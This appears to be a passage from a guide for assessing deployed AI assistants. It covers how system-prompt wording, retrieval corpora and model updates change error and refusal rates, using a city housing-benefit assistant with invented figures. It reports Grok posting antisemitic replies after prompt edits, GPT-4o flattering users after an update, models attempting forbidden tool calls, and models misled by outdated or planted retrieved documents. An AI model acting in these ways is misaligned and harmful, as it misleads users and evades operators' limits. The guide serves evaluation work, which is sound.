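| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

The cautious paragraph reduced forbidden calls in all six models, but DeepSeek also made fewer of them when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It made fewer calls overall, 1.8 per run instead of 3.4, and runs without any calls can't include forbidden ones. Nobody knows why, and an assessor could not have predicted this reaction by reading the prompt.

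A change in refusals can mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it refuses more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, which stressed aims such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. From the share H of harmful requests that a model refused and the share F of harmless requests that it refused, they calculated

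d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The average d′ was similar for prompts that stressed answering (2.46) and prompts that stressed evidence (2.25). The average c was 0.553 for prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 for prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower for the latter in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. An assessor who tested only harmful requests would record the stricter prompt as an improvement and miss the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

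System prompts also don't reliably produce the behaviour they specify. Prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of responses asking for it from 32% to 47%. A city that adds "ask for any missing facts" to its prompt still has to test whether the assistant does so. The evidence on the newest models is limited, because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal analysis. A small language model graded the responses, and a human rater agreed with 69% of the 105 labels checked.

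Two edits can also interact. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a test of Gemini 3 Flash in which the system prompt and the user's prompt were each either neutral or focused on security. Recall, the share of the cases the model should have caught that it did catch, was 52.8% when both prompts were neutral, 98.5% when only the system prompt focused on security, 67.4% when only the user's prompt did, and 85.7% when both did. Each edit raised recall when made alone, but adding the user prompt edit to the system prompt edit lowered it.

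Some changes to system prompts make little difference. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, compared general-purpose system prompts in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found no systematic effect. The comparison used only 50 samples, so it could have missed small differences.

### Wording and layout

Earlier models were sensitive even to formatting. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing features such as spacing and separators could move Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. The 2026 experiments changed wording and content, so they do not show whether newer models are still that sensitive to formatting.

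Newer models still react to instructions about format and to rewording. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona or format changed the models' internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it, and deeper changes tended to go with larger effects on behaviour. Safety instructions can still work, since Cartagena and Teixeira's cautious paragraph had large effects on tool calls.

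Rewording a grading prompt can also change how a model grades answers. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model graded responses from six models using 12 versions of the grading prompt. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models, the average spread was 13.4 percentage points over all 12 versions and 10.8 percentage points between versions that differed only in surface wording. An assessor comparing two system prompts therefore has to keep the grading prompt fixed, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the system.

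### The Grok incidents of 2025

One version of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. xAI said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* that someone made an unauthorised change to this bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, which users and journalists quickly noticed.

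xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on employees' edits, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The statement did not name the topic, the person responsible or the exact wording, so the connection with South Africa is an inference from the replies, though a strong one. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", but a model's output is not evidence of what happened inside the company. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

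Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the July failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the upstream code that assembles Grok's prompt brought back a set of outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed undesired replies the next morning and ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the cause. It blamed three lines, which told Grok to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

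An unofficial copy of the full statement, on the website *groks instructies*, adds that xAI tests the bot's system prompt and tools together with the model before release. After the incident, xAI deleted the added instructions and tested the system again on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the replies. If the copy is accurate, xAI had unknowingly run the bot with a different prompt from the one it tested.

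Publishing the prompts would not have revealed the added lines. The public repository on xAI's GitHub page is mostly written in Jinja, a language for templates that software fills in when it runs, so the final text can differ from the published file. An assessor can detect such differences by logging the complete text the live model receives and comparing it with the text used in the test.

xAI's explanation of July is documented, but the statement includes no results from the experiments, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. Other things had changed that week too. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok had instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers by July 6. On July 9, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Members of Congress asked xAI whether its tests before the May or July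 updates had shown any signs of antisemitism (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, set out the questions). In a letter to House members quoted by Jewish Insider, the company repeated that it had activated the old instructions inadvertently.

The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt but gave a definite answer under the July 6 one. Outsiders could run this comparison because the prompts were public, but the comparison could not reproduce faults in the code connecting X to the model.

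### Settings, tools and agent software

A tool can also cause a model to answer a harmless question badly. In another statement that July, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the prompt, but removing the search tool would also have prevented this fault.

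Temperature changes how the software picks each word. The software raises every word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives the right word a 90% chance and a wrong one 10% at temperature 1, the wrong word's chance falls to about 1% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 25% at temperature 2. At zero, the software takes the most likely word, so a low temperature doesn't help when that word is wrong.

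Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that more effort generally improves results but costs more, and that the improvement varies by field. If the city tests its assistant at medium effort in March and later switches to low effort to save money, the March results don't establish the error rate at the new setting.

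When an assistant is given tools, the assessor has to grade its actions as well as its messages. An assistant that can send forms may send the wrong one while giving a correct explanation. Even with the cautious paragraph, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which the model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message. A grader who read only the messages would have counted those runs as safe.

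The software that runs a model as an agent passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, limits the number of steps and may block some actions. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs in which this software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results with runs in which it did neither. With the neutral prompt, they detected no change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although they could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. But the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. If an operator later removed the blocking software, the system would leak more even if the model behaved exactly as before.

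The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards, such as filters, were on or off and to justify the choice. A test with the filters off can help show what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how often harmful answers reach users when the filters are on.

### Testing a family of permitted prompts

The most direct approach is to test the exact system prompt the city will use, in the final form its software produces. But operators edit their prompts often, and few could afford a complete assessment each time an office changes its opening hours. The assessor and the operator can instead agree in advance on which kinds of edits the operator may make.

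For the housing-benefit assistant, the family might allow a new telephone number, new opening hours, and at most one of two instructions about style at a fixed place in the prompt. Everything else would stay word for word. Suppose the assessor runs the 600 English questions from March again with each of the two instructions. The table compares the invented results with those from March:

| Variant | Materially wrong | 95% interval | Severe errors |
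|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 as tested in March | 6 (1.0%) | 0.4% to 2.2% | 0 |
| Version 7 with "Use a warm, friendly tone" | 9 (1.5%) | 0.7% to 2.8% | 0 |
| Version 7 with "Keep answers under 80 words" | 21 (3.5%) | 2.2% to 5.3% | 1 |

The average error rate is 2.0%, but the city will use one prompt at a time for everyone. If it chooses the short style, residents will face an error rate of about 3.5%, so the report should give both the average and the worst result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and mean accuracy to describe typical performance.

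Because the questions are identical, the assessor can compare the variants question by question. Suppose four questions went wrong with both version 7 and the short style, 17 with only the short style, and two with only version 7. If the style made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The assessor can be fairly confident that the word limit caused the extra errors, perhaps because shorter answers left out exceptions and deadlines.

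Smaller differences call for more caution, because the worst of several results tends to look bad by chance. If all three variants had a true error rate of 1% and the assessor tested each on a different set of 600 questions, the worst would still average about eight errors. The nine errors with the friendly tone are therefore weak evidence of harm.

One severe error in 600 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, so the short style could still meet a limit of 1%. But the error needs separate treatment, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall, and to have them fixed and retested until they are resolved. The city could drop the short style from the family, or add "always include exceptions and deadlines" to it and test the new wording.

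That new test needs fresh questions, because the city has already used the old ones to improve the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final evaluation as a starting point. If the city had reserved 150 of its 600 questions and found no severe errors in the answers, it could conclude only that severe errors occur in fewer than 2% of answers. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 fresh questions, again with no severe errors.

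Any edit outside the family of prompts and settings the assessment covered should trigger a new test before release. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators prepare regression sets, which are fixed collections of test cases for checking later changes, and help decide what should trigger reassessment. A set of 100 questions can reveal serious damage quickly, but a run with no severe errors shows only that they occur in fewer than about 3% of answers. The assessor therefore needs to run the full test on the new prompt before claiming the original bound for it.

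The assessor should also label the permitted edits. The assessor has now tested the two style instructions, the friendly tone and the word limit, and can mark the results for each as "established". Conclusions about new telephone numbers and opening hours are still only "argued", because they rest on reasoning rather than tests. Using both style instructions together is "not assessed" until someone tests the combination.

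### What suppliers can tell operators

A company that sells access to a model may have hundreds of operators, each writing its own system prompt. The company can test a sample of these prompts, but passing results don't rule out failures on the rest. If it draws 20 prompts at random from a declared family and all 20 pass, up to about 14% of the family could still fail, at 95% confidence, even if the test on each prompt is perfectly reliable. With 59 passes, the figure falls to about 5%. If an operator were using one of the failing prompts, all of its users would be affected.

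Tests cannot give a similar bound for all possible prompts, because nobody can draw a random sample from every prompt that anyone might write. Models also follow instructions, so some prompts will make them give wrong answers. If an operator writes "Tell every resident that the deadline is June 30", nearly every answer about deadlines could be wrong, however well the model did in the supplier's tests.

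The supplier can still give operators useful evidence by publishing the exact prompts and settings it tested and the spread of results, including the worst. It can also describe protections that operators can't switch off, such as a fixed output filter, provided it has tested them separately. A narrow spread is somewhat reassuring, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21-point range in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment came from only three versions of the prompt.

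An honest statement, again with invented figures, might read: "We tested this model version at medium reasoning effort with the 12 attached system prompts. It gave harmful answers to between 2 and 9 of 1,000 test requests, depending on the prompt. We have not assessed prompts that operators write themselves. Operators should run the attached test set with their own prompt, tools and filters before release."

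## Different or changing retrieval corpora

The housing-benefit assistant sends its model the same system prompt with every question, but the passages it retrieves from its corpus vary. In the March test, the passages came from 214 documents that the city had frozen on March 2. The city will keep issuing rules, forms and guidance notes, and a second city that adopted the assistant would load its own documents. In either case, the answers could get worse even if the model and prompt didn't change.

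### How a retrieval system answers

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, for example of a few hundred words each. A split can separate a table from its heading or a rule from its exception, and a scanned form may yield garbled text or none. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that passage length and filtering choices can remove the answer before any search begins.

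The software then builds an index. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. Its passages are usually ranked with BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to passages that share words with the question, especially rare ones. A dense index uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question to a list q in the same way and ranks each passage by how similar its list d is to q, typically using the cosine of the angle between them, q·d/(|q||d|).

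Both methods measure resemblance, which is a poor guide to whether a rule is still in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to any question about the policy, so their similarity scores don't show which one is current. *TimelyRAG* (2026) points out that regulations often change this way, with a few clauses amended and most of the text kept. Near-duplicates can also fill all five of the housing assistant's passage slots and push out the passage with the exception. If the question and the documents are in different languages, a keyword search may find nothing.

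Next, the software adds the best-ranked passages to the model's input, though it may drop some if space runs out. The model then writes an answer. If the passages don't contain one, the model may report that or answer from its training. If the passages conflict, it has to choose between them. Everything in an included passage becomes part of the input, so anyone who can add a document to the corpus can plant a falsehood or an instruction there.

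### Retrieval, faithfulness and truth

An assessor can't tell from a wrong answer alone which step failed, but can learn more by grading retrieval, faithfulness and truth separately. Retrieval succeeds if the passages include one that answers the question and was in force on the relevant date. An answer is faithful if it follows from the passages, and true if it is correct for the resident who asked.

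If the search returns a guidance note that the city has since replaced, and the assistant summarises it accurately, the answer is faithful to the note but false. An assistant can also give a true answer that none of the retrieved passages support, by relying on what the model learned in training. Residents then can't check the answer against its source, and the next change in the rules may make it wrong.

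Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured retrieval and faithfulness separately in 450 configurations of a RAG system and found that improving one could hurt the other. Combining techniques also improved retrieval less than their separate gains predicted, with three techniques together delivering a 17.2% improvement instead of 46.6%. The faithfulness scores are less certain because a language model assigned them, and a second model's scores for 220 examples correlated with the first's at only 0.44.

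Neither measure tests whether an answer is true. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about German statutes, therefore grades separately whether the system found the right provision and whether it applied the right version of it.

### Moving a search method to other documents

Good retrieval results on one collection may not carry over to another. *BEIR* (2021) tested ten search systems on 18 datasets from different fields without training them on those datasets (zero-shot). BM25 was a robust baseline, and dense methods often did worse. Systems that reranked the first results or compared texts in finer detail did best on average, but they required a lot of computation.

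Dense methods have since improved, but their advantage over BM25 still depends on the documents. On Levy and colleagues' mixed collection, BM25 alone scored 0.403 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and a recommended dense model scored 0.436. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap on technical documentation. BM25 placed 17.0% of the relevant documents in its first 50 results, while the dense model Qwen3 (8B) placed 43.2%.

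The best design can also depend on the size of the collection. Levy and colleagues compared designs on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents. The design that led on small collections trailed by 13.7% in ranking quality at 200,000 documents, and the order of the designs had begun to change at 25,000. A pilot with one department's files may therefore lead a city to choose the wrong design for its whole archive.

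A changing corpus does not always make retrieval worse. Kuissi and colleagues used 203 questions about LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models, to search ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. Yet 639 of the 640 key facts needed for the answers still had a supporting document, often in a different repository. For all 14 search methods, the share of relevant documents in the first 50 results changed by less than two percentage points, and the methods' ranking stayed almost the same.

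This result is reassuring for a developer choosing a search method. It is weaker evidence about answers, because the key facts came from programmers' replies to the original questions. The study shows that the later documents still supported those replies, but it does not show that the replies were still the best advice.

### Wrong documents

*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured what documents contribute by changing only their content and keeping the search software, index and prompt fixed. A language model wrote a short reference article for each of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, then produced twelve damaged versions of each article. Five models answered 700 of the questions, and the table shows the share they got right. The figures for wrong documents are averages over three degrees of subtlety. In the last column, the search could return any version, correct or damaged.

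| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Documents giving a wrong answer | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

The models scored within 1.4 points of each other with correct documents but up to 47 points apart with wrong ones, so a test on a clean corpus could not have predicted these larger differences. Doing well without documents didn't protect a model from wrong ones either. Qwen3-32B did better than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents but far worse with wrong ones. All five models did much better on the mixed collection than on the wrong documents alone, so a test on a mixed collection doesn't show the worst case.

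Yang and colleagues also report that replacing an article's content with uninformative filler lowered scores by at most five points on average. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without documents and about 96% with most of the filler articles, so those articles must have kept many of the answers. The small drop therefore probably doesn't show that models cope well with missing information. The researchers present the benchmark as a way to compare systems, not to forecast failure rates for a real collection.

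### Outdated documents

Outdated documents are harder to recognise than invented errors, because they were once correct and often come from an official source. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and kept the old and new versions in one search engine. The first five results included the current version for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. When the researchers made the search engine favour recent documents, the share of questions with an outdated version fell to 49.5%, but the share with the current version also fell, to 70.2%.

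Models then had trouble choosing between the versions, even though the prompt gave the current date, the date of each document's last change, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. When the researchers added one outdated passage, it answered 80.8% correctly and 14.6% wrongly. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers fell from 77.2% to 53.7%. Putting the newest passage first raised correct answers to 88.0% for Llama but lowered them to 40.8% for Qwen.

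Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policies, such as medical treatments that official guidance no longer recommends. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without documents. In one experiment, adding one outdated document, labelled with its year, led a Llama model to answer 30% of such questions incorrectly and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many operators give a similar instruction to prevent made-up answers. In a separate stress test, an outdated document led GPT-5.5, a newer model, to give wrong answers to 74 of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly without documents.

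The same researchers then showed models an old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was still valid in one case and had been replaced in the other. With dates alone, the models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An operator can therefore help a large model by recording each rule's end date as well as its publication date.

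### Retrieval and refusals

Retrieval can also affect whether the assistant refuses requests it should refuse, even when the documents are harmless. The Bloomberg study *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

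Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two language models classified 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs as harmless, and the researchers spot-checked the classifications. With those harmless sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with harmless ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Models sometimes turned harmless information into harmful advice, for instance by using a passage about police tracking devices to explain how to evade pursuit. They also sometimes added dangerous details from their training, although the prompt told them to use only the documents.

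The models did not receive that instruction when they answered without documents, so part of the effect may come from telling a model to summarise sources. But adding more paragraphs tended to raise the rate further, which suggests that the documents contribute too.

A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), only partly supports the finding. It tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents including one with the harmful answer, documents on the topic without that answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the harmful answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked that answer, the rate of unsafe answers was lower than or about the same as with no documents for three models, slightly higher for Phi-4, and clearly higher for Qwen-2.5-7B.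 All five models were safest with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the Bloomberg result.

The reasons for refusing changed too. Phi-4 cited safety when it had no documents and was asked about a violent method from a named book. When it had documents about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the book. A refusal based on missing information may disappear once the corpus contains that information. If the housing assistant declines to help forge a tenancy agreement because it found nothing about forgery, its behaviour could change when the city adds a caseworkers' guide to spotting forgeries. The assessor should run the refusal tests with the city's own documents loaded and record the reason the assistant gives for each refusal.

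### A rule change in July

Suppose tenants had 30 days to report a change in income, but have only 14 days for changes on or after July 1. The city adds a note about the new deadline to the index but leaves the March documents in place. The assessor then asks 600 new questions, 24 of them about income changes in July, and grades each answer in three ways. All the counts are invented.

| Questions | Number | Passage in force found | Answer faithful | Answer true |
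|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rules | 576 | 572 | 573 | 570 |
| Reporting deadline | 24 | 20 | 24 | 9 |
| All | 600 | 592 (98.7%) | 597 (99.5%) | 579 (96.5%) |

The assistant is still 96.5% accurate overall, but it gives 15 of the 24 tenants the old deadline. For four of them, the search returned only the March guidance. For the other eleven, the search returned both versions and the assistant used the wrong one. All 24 answers are faithful to a document in the index, so they would all pass a test that checks only faithfulness. If reporting late can cost a household several months of payments, all 15 wrong answers are severe errors.

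The average could also fall quickly in use. Only 4% of the test questions concern the deadline, but residents may ask about it more often after the change. If the share rises to 20%, about 13% of all answers will be materially wrong.

An old answer key would hide the problem. If the assessor grades the deadline questions against the March rules, the 15 outdated answers count as correct and the nine true ones as wrong. The measured accuracy is then 97.5%, higher than the real figure.

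Deleting the March guidance would stop these errors but cause others. A tenant whose income changed on June 20 still has 30 days, even if she asks in July. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes the same difficulty in medical negligence cases, which may depend on what doctors knew at the time of treatment. The city could keep both notes, state in each passage which income changes it covers, and have the assistant ask when the change happened. The system in *Asking For An Old Friend* goes further by taking the date from the question and searching only the provisions valid at that time. Such methods can help a great deal. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a test of questions about document versions in which *VersionRAG* (2025), a search method that tracks versions, raised accuracy from 58% to 90%.

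### Testing the corpus and its updates

The assessor should first record the corpus precisely enough to detect any change. The record should include a digital fingerprint of each file, because someone can edit a file without changing its name. It should also include the period for which each file's rules apply, the passage length, the embedding model, and the date the index was built. If the corpus updates every night, the assessor can test a saved copy and have the live system log the passages it retrieves for each answer.

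Ordinary questions rarely test how the assistant handles gaps and conflicts, so the assessor has to create such cases. To test gaps, the assessor can remove every document that answers a set of 100 questions, then count how often the assistant says it has no answer and refers the resident to an adviser. To test conflicts, the assessor can ask about replaced rules twice, once with both versions in the index and once with only the old one, because results on a mixed collection can look much better than the worst case. Some of these questions should be about events before the change, to which the old rule still applies.

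The assessor should also sample each important group of documents separately, such as forms, guidance notes and rules amended in the past year. A random sample of 600 questions included only 24 about the reporting deadline. To claim the 1% bound on severe errors for recently amended rules, the assessor needs the usual 299 prompts with no severe errors, all on those rules and spread over many amendments.

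An automated grader can miss outdated citations if it relies on an incomplete list of replaced documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, and in some runs also a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted 24 replacements from this record. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 outdated citations without the record but only one with it, and GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to nine. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models caught many of the errors they had missed, but the warning also brought back false alarms about standards still in force. A city that gives its grader a list of replaced documents should therefore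 have a person check the list, and a sample of the grades, against the official rules.

The assessor and the city can agree in advance which updates require new tests:

| Change to the corpus | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Minor correction, such as a telephone number | Repeat the stored searches; regrade answers whose passages changed |
| New, amended or withdrawn rule | New questions and answer key for that rule, covering dates before and after the change |
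| New file format or language | A fresh sample of questions on those documents |
| New passage length, embedding model or index | Retrieval on all stored questions; regrade answers whose passages changed |
| Much larger collection | Retrieval on the full collection, plus the tests for gaps and conflicts |
| Documents that outsiders can write or edit | Tests for hostile use |

Repeating the stored searches takes little work because nobody has to grade an answer. If a question returns the same passages in the same order, the model receives the same input, so the old grade still applies, apart from variation between runs, as long as the correct answer has not changed. Suppose 540 of the 600 questions return the same passages after an update. The assessor has only 60 answers to regrade, and can estimate that the update affects about 8% to 13% of questions of this kind. However, comparing passages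 can miss a change in the correct answer. In July, the search returned only old guidance for four of the deadline questions, so the comparison might have shown no change for them.

This shortcut would save no work for a second city with its own rules, because every passage would be new. The March results might help that city choose a search method, but the truth of the assistant's answers there would be "not assessed" until somebody tested it with that city's documents.

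## When the model version changes

Configuration HB-1 used the supplier's fixed release of January 12. Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire that release and offers a newer one with higher benchmark scores. The city can keep its system prompt, documents and filters unchanged, but it has no test results for the assistant it is about to run.

### What can change under one name

A model's answers depend on its weights and on the software that uses those weights to generate text. Retraining produces new weights. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights for some purpose, such as a friendlier tone, but the same weights contribute to answers on every other subject, so those answers can change too. Compression stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word. This rarely matters when one word is much more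 likely than the others, but when two are almost equally likely, it can reverse their order, which may change the rest of the answer. The serving software, which spreads the work over many processors and picks each word, can introduce errors even if the weights stay the same.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, without changing its name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), developers could access the updated model as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", a label that doesn't identify one fixed version. One name can also cover two versions at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says that from August 6 ChatGPT ran new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. A report that gives results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to specify whether they are for the July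 or August version.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% in March to 51% in June.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through.

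The model's results on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality were generally good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, and the company separately tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update.

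The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

By Sunday, April 27, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking future releases, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The explanation of the cause is the company's own early assessment and includes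 no figures that would let outsiders judge how much each change contributed.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's Claude models caused some users to receive worse answers (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

Starting on August 5, the first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected only 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company balanced traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users got repeated poor answers while most noticed nothing. The share peaked at 0.18% for requests made through Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% for those made through Google's.

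The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai script could appear in the middle of an English answer. The third arose when new code for picking the next word exposed an older compiler bug, which sometimes made the software drop the most probable word. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated factors such as which operations had run just before.

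Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups did not reveal these faults. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another may be that a small test includes too few affected answers to reveal them. If 0.8% of the housing assessor's 600 prompts had gone to the wrong servers, about five answers would have been affected. Even if one in ten of those had become materially wrong, the expected number of errors would have risen by only about half.

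User reports eventually led to an investigation, but at first engineers could not tell them apart from the usual complaints, and privacy rules limited which conversations they could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live systems.

### Gains and losses in 2026

Anthropic had another such episode with its programming tool Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but the change began clearing it at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. In April,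 the company added an instruction to keep answers short.

The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. The idle-session fault also got through code reviews and automated tests. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so an assessor testing through the API would have found nothing wrong with the models while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

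A new model version often improves in some respects and gets worse in others. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it replaced, and scored 15.6 points higher on a test of health questions for clinicians. However, OpenAI measured a statistically significant increase in bad responses in simulated conversations about self-harm. Trials with real users showed no such increase, and the company said it would investigate the discrepancy.

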